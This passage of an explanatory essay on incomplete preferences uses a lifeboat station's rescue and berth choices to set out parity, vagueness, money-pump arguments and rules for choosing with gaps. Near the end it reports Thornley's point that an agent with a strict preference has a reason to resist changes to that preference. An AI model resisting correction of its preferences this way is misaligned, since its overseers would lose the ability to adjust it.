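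The normative doubt matters because violating completeness may not seem like a mistake in the way that violating transitivity does. Someone who notices that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will usually conclude that she has made a mistake. But she may see nothing to correct in never having ranked the pyramids against the giant panda, and the completeness axiom doesn't determine which she should put first. This makes completeness harder to accept, but it doesn't show that the axiom is false.

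### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for real gaps uses examples like one the philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other. But in the philosopher Ruth Chang's version, adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary doesn't seem to make music the better choice, so the careers don't seem equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences back to the 1950s.

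To apply the argument to the committee, let Rocks⁺ be the same rescue as Rocks, except that the crew also recovers the four people's luggage.

1. Neither Sailor nor Rocks is better than the other.
2. Rocks⁺ is better than Rocks.
3. Rocks⁺ is not better than Sailor.
4. Therefore, neither Sailor nor Rocks is at least as good as the other.

If Sailor and Rocks tied, then Rocks⁺ ≻ Rocks would give Rocks⁺ ≻ Sailor by transitivity, which contradicts premise 3. So they don't tie, and by premise 1 neither is better, so the ranking has a gap between them.

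Premise 2 is the hardest to deny. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that if something improves on one dimension and gets worse on none, it is better overall. Recovering the luggage is an improvement of this kind.

Premises 1 and 3 are more doubtful. The committee believes them because it can't say which rescue is better, but that doesn't show that neither is better. A critic could also reject transitivity, as the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have done for some comparisons, but that doesn't help a designer who wants an order.

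Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, suspect that the argument proves too much. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would have put either ahead. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl suggest that "equally good" often covers a range of cases, and that mentioning a small improvement makes the standard stricter halfway through the argument. Premises 1 and 3 may be true by the loose standard and premise 2 by the strict one, without all three being true by the same standard.

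Philosophers have four main accounts of pairs like Sailor and Rocks.

| Account | How the two rescues compare | Response to the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | one is better or they tie, but nobody knows which | premise 1 or 3 is false |
| Incomparability | they don't compare at all | the argument is sound |
| Parity | they compare in a fourth way | the argument is sound, but they are still comparable |
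| Vagueness | it is indeterminate whether one is better or they tie | the premises can't all be true, though none is definitely false |

### A ranking that nobody knows

Failing to find an answer is weak evidence that there isn't one. The committee's cycle of Boat, Whale and Harbour came from overlooking the danger of each trip, and it disappeared once the committee took that danger into account. Some gaps may have the same kind of cause, but closing them would require facts that are difficult or impossible to obtain.

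The main objection is that many hard cases remain hard even when the facts are known. During the Second World War, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother. Andersson and Herlitz argue in *Value Incommensurability* that studying the alternatives or asking experts won't settle whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to a parent.

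A defender of the ignorance account can reply that the student doesn't know the correct way to weigh the two duties. But then something has to make one weighting correct. Dorr and colleagues quote a 1975 example from Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. We count both abilities as signs of cleverness and have no rule for weighing them, so it is unclear what would make Smith cleverer. There could be a correct weighting that nobody can discover, but a designer couldn't use it.

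### Values that don't compare

Raz accepts the conclusion of the small-improvement argument and turns it into a test. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option, real or possible, is better than one of them but not the other. He uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "incomparable" for pairs that don't compare in any way, so two options could be on a par and still be comparable.

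Raz also argues that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Suppose someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month, and you are indignant. He thinks you are indignant because people can have this kind of companionship only if they believe that it and money are incommensurable. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. If he is right, a designer who sets any exchange rate between the two has misunderstood companionship.

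Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. Someone who has no such relationship can compare money and company freely. The argument is also about special relationships, and the crew may not know any of the people involved, so it gives little reason to think that Sailor and Rocks are incomparable.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that a comparison of two goods' overall value is neither true nor false if making it serves no practical purpose. Her example is ranking all works of art. Chang replies that we sometimes need to make the comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. A lifeboat station with two calls and one boat needs to compare the calls, so Anderson's argument better supports leaving out pairs of options that will never be available in the same choice.

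### Parity

*Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang, 1997) denies that any bearers of value are incomparable. Chang agrees that sometimes two things aren't equally good and neither is better, but argues that they can still be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equally good.

Chang's chaining argument concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Each step back up the series is a small change of this kind, so every sculptor is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

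The same argument applies to the lifeboat. Saving the sailor is clearly better than sparing four people a cold. If we make what the four would suffer slightly worse at each step until we reach Rocks, no step makes the two rescues incomparable. If the small-improvement argument has also shown that neither rescue is better and that they aren't equally good, they must be on a par.

But this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains must. Making the injuries slightly worse doesn't seem to stop Sailor from being better either. If that held at every step, Sailor would be better than Rocks, so the two wouldn't be on a par. Chang therefore needs a reason to trust the claim that small steps preserve comparability but not the claim that they preserve betterness.

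Wlodek Rabinowicz makes parity less mysterious by defining it in terms of the preferences reason permits. X is better than Y if reason requires you to prefer X, and the two are on a par if reason permits you to prefer either. Dorr and colleagues object to his definition of "at least as good". Suppose reason requires you to prefer X or be indifferent, but permits either attitude. By Rabinowicz's definitions, X is then at least as good as Y and Y is not at least as good as X, yet X isn't better. That conflicts with the usual definition of strict preference.

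Two scenarios that are on a par still count as a missing comparison in the relation ≽, because neither is at least as good as the other. A designer who wants to distinguish parity from incomparability has to record parity separately.

### Vagueness

"Bald" is vague because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. "Better" may be vague in the same way. Suppose the committee thinks saving a life matters as much as sparing between three and six people an injury, but has no more exact view. Recovering the luggage matters a tenth as much as sparing one person an injury.

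| A life counts for | Sailor and Rocks | Sailor and Rocks⁺ | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 injuries | Rocks is better | Rocks⁺ is better | 1 and 3 |
| 4 injuries | they tie | Rocks⁺ is better | 3 |
| 6 injuries | Sailor is better | Sailor is better | 1 |

Each weight gives a complete order and makes at least one premise of the small-improvement argument false. But no premise is false at every weight, so each can seem acceptable on its own. Dorr and colleagues offer a diagnosis of this kind. The vagueness account explains the missing comparison without introducing a new relation, and it assumes little that is controversial, since almost everyone accepts that some words are vague.

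John Broome went further and argued in 1997 that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which Dorr and colleagues state for any comparative. Applied to "better", the principle is that if y is not better than x, and it is not definitely false that x is better than y, then x is better than y.

Suppose we gradually make the injuries in Rocks worse. At first Sailor is better, then there is a range of real gaps, and finally preventing the injuries is better. It is presumably vague where that range ends. If so, for some version z near the end, Sailor is not better than z, but it isn't definitely false that z is better than Sailor. By the collapsing principle, z is then better than Sailor, so z isn't a borderline case. A range of real gaps therefore can't have a vague end. Broome concludes that the whole middle range is vague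 instead. The principle doesn't apply there, because it isn't definitely false that Sailor is better, nor that preventing the injuries is better.

The principle is the weak point. Dorr and colleagues, who share Broome's conclusion, give a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier, so it already includes some of the crown. But the statue also isn't heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it isn't definitely false that they are heavier than the statue. By the principle, they are heavier, so the statue doesn't include all of the crown. Together, these results imply that only part of the crown belongs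 to the statue, which is absurd. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious and the argument unconvincing. Other philosophers have defended revised versions, but the vagueness account doesn't depend on any of them.

Chang objects to explaining missing comparisons as vagueness. We may decide to call a borderline bald man bald, but she thinks that when we can't rank two careers, there is still a question about how to resolve the matter, and people who answer it differently disagree about something substantive. Dorr and colleagues reply that it is also vague where a series of steadily improving careers starts to be good, and that we can't settle that arbitrarily while remaining at a loss about how the careers compare. The reply seems right, because some vague questions matter a lot, and people can care which answer they adopt even if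 the word "better" allows several.

### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues also argue for completeness from the way comparative words work. Their principle, Comparability, applies to any comparative, such as "taller", "funnier" or "better":

If x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of the two is at least as F as the other.

The condition excludes cases such as the square root of two, which isn't as tall as anything. They don't claim that we can always find out how two things compare.

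Part of their evidence is that people infer "Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's". If two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. People don't reason this way about every relation, since nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

It doesn't sound odd to say "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" when the papers have very different strengths. It should sound odd if, as an opponent might say, anyone who uses "as good as" takes for granted that the two things are comparable.

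Their other main argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. Suppose we list clarinet careers by salary in steps of ten dollars. If the small-improvement argument works, it should work anywhere on the list, so for any two neighbouring clarinet careers, some law career should be incomparable with both.

Now suppose x and x⁺ are neighbouring clarinet careers, and x⁺ is good but x is not. Any law career y is either good or not good.

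- If y is good, it is better than x.
- If y is not good, x⁺ is better than y.

So no law career has a gap with both x and x⁺, although these two differ by only ten dollars, like every other pair of neighbours. A defender of gaps could accept one exception here, but would then have to accept many, because the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best".

*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. A simple model shows how the principle could fail. Suppose there are two acceptable ways of weighing the values, and an option is good only if it scores above 5 under both.

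| Option | First weighting | Second weighting | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 6 | yes |
| y | 4 | 9 | no |

If "better" also requires a higher score on both weightings, then x is good and y is not, but x isn't better than y. The model is consistent, but that doesn't show that "good" and "better" have these meanings in English. Dorr and colleagues find it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

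Chrisoula Andreou thinks there is also a way around a variation, the "huge-improvement argument". She suggests that if there are any cases of incomparability, at least one of the options is hard to classify as positive, negative or fairly neutral. In *Consequences of Comparability*, a companion to their defence of the principle, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from it and grant that some readers may see these as more reasons to reject it.

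The linguistic evidence supports completeness for "better" in its ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that a designer's ranking must be complete. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can define a relation that has gaps. Logicians, for example, sometimes say that one claim is "at least as strong as" another when it implies the other, which leaves many pairs of claims unranked. The unanimity rule for combining people's rankings also defines a relation with gaps. Even if one of the two rescues must be better or they must tie, Comparability doesn't determine which, so the committee still has to decide how to rank them.

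### Telling the cases apart

None of these arguments settles the dispute, so a designer needs evidence about each pair. She should first check that everyone is answering the same question. "Better" always means better in some respect, and a committee may seem unable to rank two rescues because some members are thinking about morality and others about the station's reputation. Andreou's suggestion is also a reason to ask how good or bad each scenario is by itself, since the difficulty may lie in one scenario rather than in the comparison.

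The designer can then ask three questions. The table gives the answers to expect in each case.

| Question | Tie | Ignorance | Vagueness | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a slight improvement to either scenario decide it? | yes | not usually | not usually | not usually |
| Do more facts or more thought decide it? | no | yes, if they are available | no | no |
| Would it be a mistake to put one scenario first? | yes | possibly | not clearly | yes |

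She should try improving each scenario in turn. If Rocks is already slightly better, improving Rocks will seem to settle the comparison, but slightly improving Sailor may not. She should also check that people prefer Rocks⁺ to Rocks when they compare them directly. If they don't, they are ignoring small differences, and she can learn little from their answer about Sailor.

Regret isn't good evidence that a comparison is missing. James Griffin pointed out that a gain may not replace what we lose, even when we clearly prefer the gain. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate without doubting the choice. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother in a concentration camp has to choose which of her two children will live. The choice is agonising, but the two outcomes may be equally bad. A wish to toss a coin, as in the kidney experiments, doesn't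 show whether two options are tied or the comparison is missing either.

Vagueness and a real gap are the hardest to tell apart. Dorr and colleagues notice that philosophers who argue for gaps tend to hedge. Derek Parfit, for instance, wrote that there are "no precise truths" about some comparisons of pain, but we would expect someone to say the same about a vague word. The designer can therefore ask whether the committee is sure that neither rescue is better, or just unsure whether either is.

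She can also propose an exact weight for a life. If the members would accept any weight from three to six injuries, "better" is probably vague for them. If they object to every weight because they think the two goods shouldn't have an exchange rate, their objection is some evidence of a real gap, though that belief could be wrong.

What the designer should do depends on the result.

- **Tie:** record a tie and let any slight advantage break it.
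- **Ignorance:** mark the pair as unfinished and note which facts or arguments could settle it. If the system needs an answer before then, label the ranking as provisional.
- **Vagueness:** keep the whole range of acceptable weights and rank only the pairs on which they all agree. With weights from three to six, saving the sailor ranks above sparing two people an injury and below sparing seven. The designer may also pick one weight, as a legislature picks an age limit, if she records it as a convention.
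- **Real gap:** leave the pair unranked and record the reason. Picking a weight would add a comparison that the values don't support. If the committee thinks the rescues are on a par, the designer can record that too, but neither ranks at least as high as the other.

When the evidence is unclear, treating a gap as ignorance is usually the safer starting point. The designer wastes some time if the gap turns out to be real, but if she declares it real too early, nobody will look for the fact that could have shown which people to rescue. The exception is an inquiry with a deadline, where a committee under pressure to produce an answer may invent one.

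The committee ranked Sailor above Rocks after thinking again, without new facts. If its members now believe the opposite ranking would have been a mistake, they probably overlooked a reason the first time. If they would have accepted either ranking as long as the station had one, they adopted a convention and should record it as one.

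## Choosing when comparisons are missing

A lifeboat station needs a winter berth for its boat. Its committee scores three berths from 0 to 10 on two values: how quickly the crew could reach people in danger, and how well the crew could protect the fishing fleet.

| Berth | People | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| A (north quay) | 8 | 3 |
| A⁺ (north quay with a floodlit slipway) | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| B (south quay) | 4 | 7 |

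A⁺ is better than A because it scores higher on both values. The committee can't rank B against A or A⁺. It has looked for missing facts and tried weighting the values, and it has concluded that both comparisons really are missing. It still has to decide where the boat will spend the winter.

### Filling the gaps

The committee could fill the gaps anyway by adopting a completion, which is a complete order that keeps every ranking in the incomplete relation. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order without ties has a completion. Kenneth Arrow later stated the same result for partial orders with ties, and Bengt Hansson proved it. For a finite list, the proof fills one gap at a time, as in the earlier check of the station's five scenarios. For infinite lists, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a completion exists without giving a way to construct one.

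A relation that isn't transitive may have no completion. The economist Kotaro Suzumura showed that a relation has a completion if and only if no cycle of "at least as good" comparisons contains a strict preference.

The condition is necessary because a completion must keep every existing comparison. If x ≻ y and there is also a chain y ≽ … ≽ x, transitivity gives y ≽ x, which contradicts x ≻ y. If there is no such chain, the designer can add every comparison that follows by transitivity without weakening any strict preference. The result is transitive, so Hansson's proof applies to it.

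| Judgements | Acyclic? | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, gap between x and z | yes | x ≻ y ≻ z |
| x ≻ y, y ∼ z, gap between x and z | yes | x ≻ y ∼ z |
| x ≻ y, y ∼ z, z ∼ x | yes | none |

As before, a search for strict cycles would miss the problem with the third relation.

The committee's ranking of the berths is transitive, so it has completions. One way to find them is to give people a weight w and the fleet a weight 1 − w.

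| Weight on people | A | A⁺ | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 | B ≻ A⁺ ≻ A |
| 0.45 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.65 | A⁺ ≻ B ≻ A |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B |

Two more completions have ties, one between B and A⁺ and the other between B and A. None of the five puts A first, so the committee can rule out A without filling in any missing comparison. But the committee sends the boat south if it uses a weight of 0.4 and north if it uses 0.6, and the choice of berth depends only on the weight. The theorems guarantee that the committee can complete its ranking, but they give it no reason to prefer either weight.

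In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness and points out that it doesn't require an opinion about every pair in advance. An agent needs only a method for ranking any two options when it has to, just as a calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than a list of sums. A fixed weight is such a method. Filling gaps case by case is riskier, because an arbitrary decision to rank A above B would also rank A⁺, an improved version of A, above B.

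### Keeping several utility functions

The committee could keep both weights, 0.4 and 0.6, and use a separate utility function for each. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that this approach also works for lotteries. They dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and used a somewhat stronger form of continuity. A set of utility functions then represents the preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

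A designer could also use a more permissive rule, under which X is at least as good as Y if at least one function gives X at least as high a value as Y.

| Pair | Higher at 0.4 | Higher at 0.6 | If every function must agree | If one function is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A⁺ and A | A⁺ | A⁺ | A⁺ ≻ A | A⁺ ≻ A |
| A⁺ and B | B | A⁺ | gap | tie |
| A and B | B | A | gap | tie |

Suppose one scenario counts as at least as good as another only when every function agrees. The resulting relation is transitive, because each function's ranking is transitive, but it is incomplete whenever the functions disagree about a pair. If a single function is enough, the relation is complete, because each function ranks every pair, but it may not be transitive. For example, A is at least as good as B at a weight of 0.6, and B is at least as good as A⁺ at 0.4, but A is not at least as good as A⁺ at either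 weight.

Both rules permit A⁺ and B but not A. Like Sen's Pareto-extension rule, the permissive rule only relabels the gaps as ties.

The same contrast arises when an agent is unsure of probabilities. Suppose one forecast gives the coxswain a 30% chance of reaching the four people on the rocks, and another gives her 60%. She counts rescuing them as 1, saving the fishing boat as 0.5 and doing neither as 0. Going north is then worth 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the forecast, and going south is worth a certain 0.5. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) compares two established models of such cases. In Truman Bewley's model, one option ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every forecast, so there is a gap between north and south. In Lehrer and Teper's model, doing at least as well under one forecast is enough, so each option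 ranks at least as high as the other and they tie.

Nakamura and Yanagita also study mixtures of the two. Suppose several experts each have a set of forecasts. One test of whether X is at least as good as Y is whether at least one expert's forecasts all support X. The other is whether every expert has at least one forecast that supports X. Accepting X when it passes either test ensures completeness. Requiring it to pass both ensures a weak form of transitivity, which prevents an uncertain option from reversing the ranking of two certain ones. Averaging X's margins on the two tests ensures both properties, but ordinary transitivity can still fail.

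### Rules for acting on an incomplete ranking

If the committee keeps the gaps in its ranking, it needs a rule for choosing between A⁺ and B. The most permissive rule allows any maximal option. Here that rule excludes only A, so two committees with the same values could choose different berths.

This rule can also be too permissive when the relation isn't transitive. In the example with x ≻ y, y ∼ z and a gap between x and z, nothing is strictly better than z, so z is maximal, although the only completion puts x above z. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) uses a stricter rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Bradley's rule first removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that ties with one already removed. Here it removes y and then z.

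A designer could also restrict the choice to options that at least one utility function ranks first. Suppose a fourth berth, M, lies midway between the quays and scores 5.6 on both values. M is maximal, because it beats A⁺ at a weight of 0.4 and B at 0.6, but it isn't first at any weight. The restriction would therefore exclude it, which is reasonable if the right way to compare berths is a weighted sum. But a committee that wants to avoid doing badly on either value might rank berths by their lower score, which would put M first. Before ruling out a compromise, a designer should therefore check that her set of functions isn't too narrow.

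Bewley suggested that people keep what they have unless an alternative is better on every forecast. Applied to several utility functions, this rule keeps a boat at B or A⁺ if it is already there. The rule makes an agent predictable and avoids pointless moves. However, it gives no answer when neither option is the status quo, as in most emergencies. It can also block improvements. Suppose the station is at A, and the harbour company will lease it A⁺ only if it first moves to B. B is not better than A on every utility function, so the station stays at A and never gets the slipway.

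Tossing a coin gives each option a chance, which can be fairer when the options would benefit different people. But separate tosses can together lead to a bad result. If the station is at A⁺ and tosses a coin to decide whether to move to B, and later tosses another to decide whether to move from B to A, it has a 25% chance of ending at A, although it preferred neither move. A single toss at the start between staying at A⁺ and settling at B avoids this.

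Finally, the agent can refer the choice to a person. In the model by Benavoli and colleagues, this is useful because she knows her own preferences and the machine lacks that information. But if she can't compare the options either, she has no ranking of them to reveal, and her answer is another arbitrary choice. Referring the choice to her may still be right because she is accountable for it, but it takes time that a crew at sea may not have. If the machine records her answer as a preference, it also fills in the missing comparison by accident.

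### From A⁺ to B to A

The 25% chance of ending at A is an example of the best-known objection to gaps. Suppose the station is at A⁺ and the harbour company offers to exchange that berth for B. Later the company offers to exchange B for A, since another tenant now has the slipway.

The committee may exchange A⁺ for B because B isn't worse, and then B for A because A isn't worse. If it makes both exchanges, it ends up with A, which is worse on both values than the A⁺ it could have kept. This loss depends on there being a gap, because if A⁺ and B had tied, B would have been better than A by transitivity, and the committee would have refused the second exchange.

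This kind of argument is called a money pump because a trader could charge for the exchanges. Chang described this one in 1997. Gustafsson concedes that it is weak as a form of exploitation, because nothing compels the committee to accept either offer. If the committee stops at B, the company has only exchanged one berth for another.

Gustafsson therefore looks for the mistake in accepting both exchanges. He argues that a series of choices can't be irrational unless the agent's preferences or one of the choices is. If the preferences are not at fault, the mistake must be the first exchange, because by the second, A⁺ is no longer available and A is no worse than B. Whether the first exchange is rational can't depend on what the committee does later, so it is a mistake even if the committee then keeps B. He concludes that an agent should not give up an option for a later choice that could leave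 it with a slightly worse version of that option and could not leave it with anything better.

Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that a series of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. Moving from A⁺ to B is an improvement at a weight of 0.4, and moving from B to A is an improvement at 0.6, but no single weight makes ending at A better than staying at A⁺. Each exchange is therefore permissible, and only the combination is wrong. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the combination can't guide anyone, because it doesn't require the agent to choose differently at any point.

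His cautious principle prevents the loss in the first example, but he shows that it leads to a loss in another. This other example adds two berths, each slightly worse than one already on the list. A⁻ scores 7.5 and 2.5, and B⁻ scores 3.9 and 6.9. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, there is still a gap between each of the northern berths and B, and between A⁺ and B⁻. The station has A⁺, and the committee knows in advance that it will get up to four offers.

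| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with A | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | ends with A⁻ | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | ends with B | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | ends with B⁻ | keeps A⁺ |

The committee works backwards from the last offer.

1. At offer 4, it might choose either B⁻ or A⁺, because there is a gap between them.
2. At offer 3, it can take B. Refusing might lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, or to A⁺, which isn't better. By the cautious principle, it accepts.
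3. At offer 2, the choice is in effect between A⁻ and B. There is a gap, so it might choose either.
4. At offer 1, it can take A. Refusing might lead to A⁻, which is worse than A, or to B, which isn't better. It accepts.

The committee ends with A, although refusing all four offers would have kept A⁺. Each step now follows from the cautious principle, so the committee must take the loss. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires completeness. His money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness, so much of his defence of expected utility depends on his argument for it.

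### Refusing what is worse than an option already passed up

The steps above assume that an option no longer matters once it is unavailable. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy without this assumption, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, a committee that has moved from A⁺ to B refuses to move on to A. In the series of four offers, a committee that has refused A won't accept A⁻ at offer 2, and one that has refused B won't accept B⁻ at offer 4. The committee can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that it will end with either B or A⁺.

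Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers will come, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. Y is worse than X, so the policy requires Z. Choosing Z would go against the agent's preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that reasons backwards would have foreseen this and taken X.

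Gustafsson's objection is that X is a sunk cost. He thinks that once A⁺ is unavailable, only the comparison between A and B should matter, and the committee has no preference between them. Thornley's policy takes the past into account only to choose between options that the committee's present preferences leave open. That seems a reasonable way to break a deadlock, and the committee loses nothing by its own standards. It doesn't follow that abandoning the policy would be irrational, which is the question that concerns Gustafsson. A designer can avoid that question by building the policy into the system.

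The system then has to keep track of the options it has turned down. If the committee's members change every year and nobody tells the new members about the slipway, they may move the boat from B to A in good faith.

Petersen develops the policy into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers all the plans still open to it, keeps those that Bradley's rule permits, and picks one that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that an agent that follows this rule and whose preferences satisfy Suzumura's condition never ends up with something worse than it could have had. The result holds whether the agent chooses the plan that looks best now or works backwards from its later choices. If the offers it receives depend on chance, the first method also requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do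 afterwards.

### Whether such an agent becomes complete

If these rules work, gaps don't have to cause losses. But an agent that follows one of these rules may behave more and more like an agent without gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps would gain by committing to a more complete ranking. They imagine two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. Their vetoes can leave them with mushroom when agreeing in advance would have got them pepperoni.

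Suppose the station has no berth, which is worse than having any of the three. It will get two offers, either B and then A⁺ or A and then B, with equal probability. Accepting the second offer means giving up the first. If the committee switches only to something better, it takes the first offer and refuses the second, so it ends with B or A with equal probability.

Now suppose the committee commits in advance to the order A⁺ ≻ B ≻ A. It accepts the second offer in both cases and ends with A⁺ or B. The chance of B is still 50%, but the 50% chance of A has become a 50% chance of A⁺. If the first sequence is twice as likely as the second, the committee can get a similar improvement by committing to accept A⁺ only half the time. The chance of B then stays at two thirds, and the one-third chance of A becomes a one-third chance of A⁺.

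Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent can always improve on them until it in effect maximises one utility function. They acknowledge that the agent in their model, oddly, thinks ahead when it makes the commitment but considers only the present offer when it trades. They suggest that the model could still describe an agent whose preferences a designer or training process chose beforehand.

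In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the loss comes from the rule of keeping what you have. An agent that looks ahead can get the same improvement without committing to a complete order. Wentworth objects that real agents don't know which offers will come. Thornley answers that they can plan with probabilities, as the committee's choice illustrates. The committee has four plans, and the middle columns give each plan's expected value at the two weights.

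| Swaps B for A⁺? | Swaps A for B? | Ends with | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | Matching completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | A⁺ or B | 5.65 | 5.85 | A⁺ ≻ B ≻ A |
| yes | no | A⁺ or A | 5.25 | 6.25 | A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B |
| no | yes | B | 5.8 | 5.2 | B ≻ A⁺ ≻ A |
| no | no | B or A | 5.4 | 5.6 | none |

The first plan is better than the last at both weights, so the committee rules out the last. It has no preference among the other three. Thornley is therefore right that the committee doesn't need a complete order to avoid the loss. But each remaining plan is one the committee would choose if its preferences were completed in some way. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* similarly objects that under Petersen's rule the agent's preferences still become complete, but at the first step instead of later.

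Petersen answers that choosing a plan differs from preferring it. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off for the water. Similarly, after choosing one of the three plans, the committee could choose another the next time it faced the same offers. It would also have no reason to make a small sacrifice to get one of these plans instead of another, whereas a committee with the order A⁺ ≻ B ≻ A would.

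The mule example doesn't cover an agent that comes across options it has never considered. Petersen proves that some gaps always remain for such agents, however many choices they make. Nothing changes unless new options appear, and then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete the agent's behaviour can become.

These results assume that the agent keeps its preferences, and Thornley admits that it might not. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change to that preference, because it would then choose Y. An agent with a gap between X and Y has no such reason, since it currently finds either choice acceptable. He calls this a serious limitation. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore doesn't show that gaps must disappear, but an agent's preferences don't guarantee that they will last.

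### Taking the sugar

The committee ruled out the last plan because the first has a higher expected value at both weights. The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a difficulty for this reasoning in *Take the Sugar* (2010). In a version with the berths, a donor has tossed a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes holds the lease for A and which holds the lease for B. She then adds a small grant to the right-hand envelope. The grant raises both scores of the berth in that envelope by 0.5, turning A into A⁺ or B into B⁺. B⁺ scores 4.5 and 7.5.

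| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | B | A⁺ | gap |
| Tails | A | B⁺ | gap |

One rule is to compare the envelopes by their expected utility under each function. At a weight of 0.4, the left envelope is worth 5.4 and the right 5.9. At 0.6, they are worth 5.6 and 6.1. The right envelope is worth more under both functions, so the committee must take it. The same conclusion follows without numbers, because each envelope has an equal chance of holding either lease and only the right one has a grant.

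The other rule is to compare the envelopes' contents for each result of the toss. After heads, the committee would have no preference between A⁺ and B, and after tails, none between B⁺ and A. The committee therefore knows that it would have no preference if it saw inside the envelopes, and it is hard to see why being unable to see inside should oblige it to take the right-hand one.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that decision theory should advise agents whose preferences have gaps instead of treating them as irrational. They also argue that any theory that does so must permit an option if, whatever the facts turn out to be, no alternative has a better result. This condition allows the committee to take either envelope.

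It is a poor guide for a system that faces many such choices. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of envelopes, with a separate toss for each pair, and the scores add up. Always taking the right-hand envelope gives a higher total on both values than always taking the left if the coin lands heads between 438 and 562 times, which has a probability of about 99.99%. With 100 pairs, the probability that the right-hand envelopes give a higher total on both values is about 81%. The case for requiring the grant is therefore strong for a policy and weaker for a single choice.

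The disagreement also affects Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Of the four plans, never swapping ends with B or A, and always swapping ends with A⁺ or B. There is a gap between the two results whichever sequence of offers comes. Bales and colleagues' condition therefore allows the committee to keep its first offer both times, so it need not make the improvement.

### Agents with deliberate gaps

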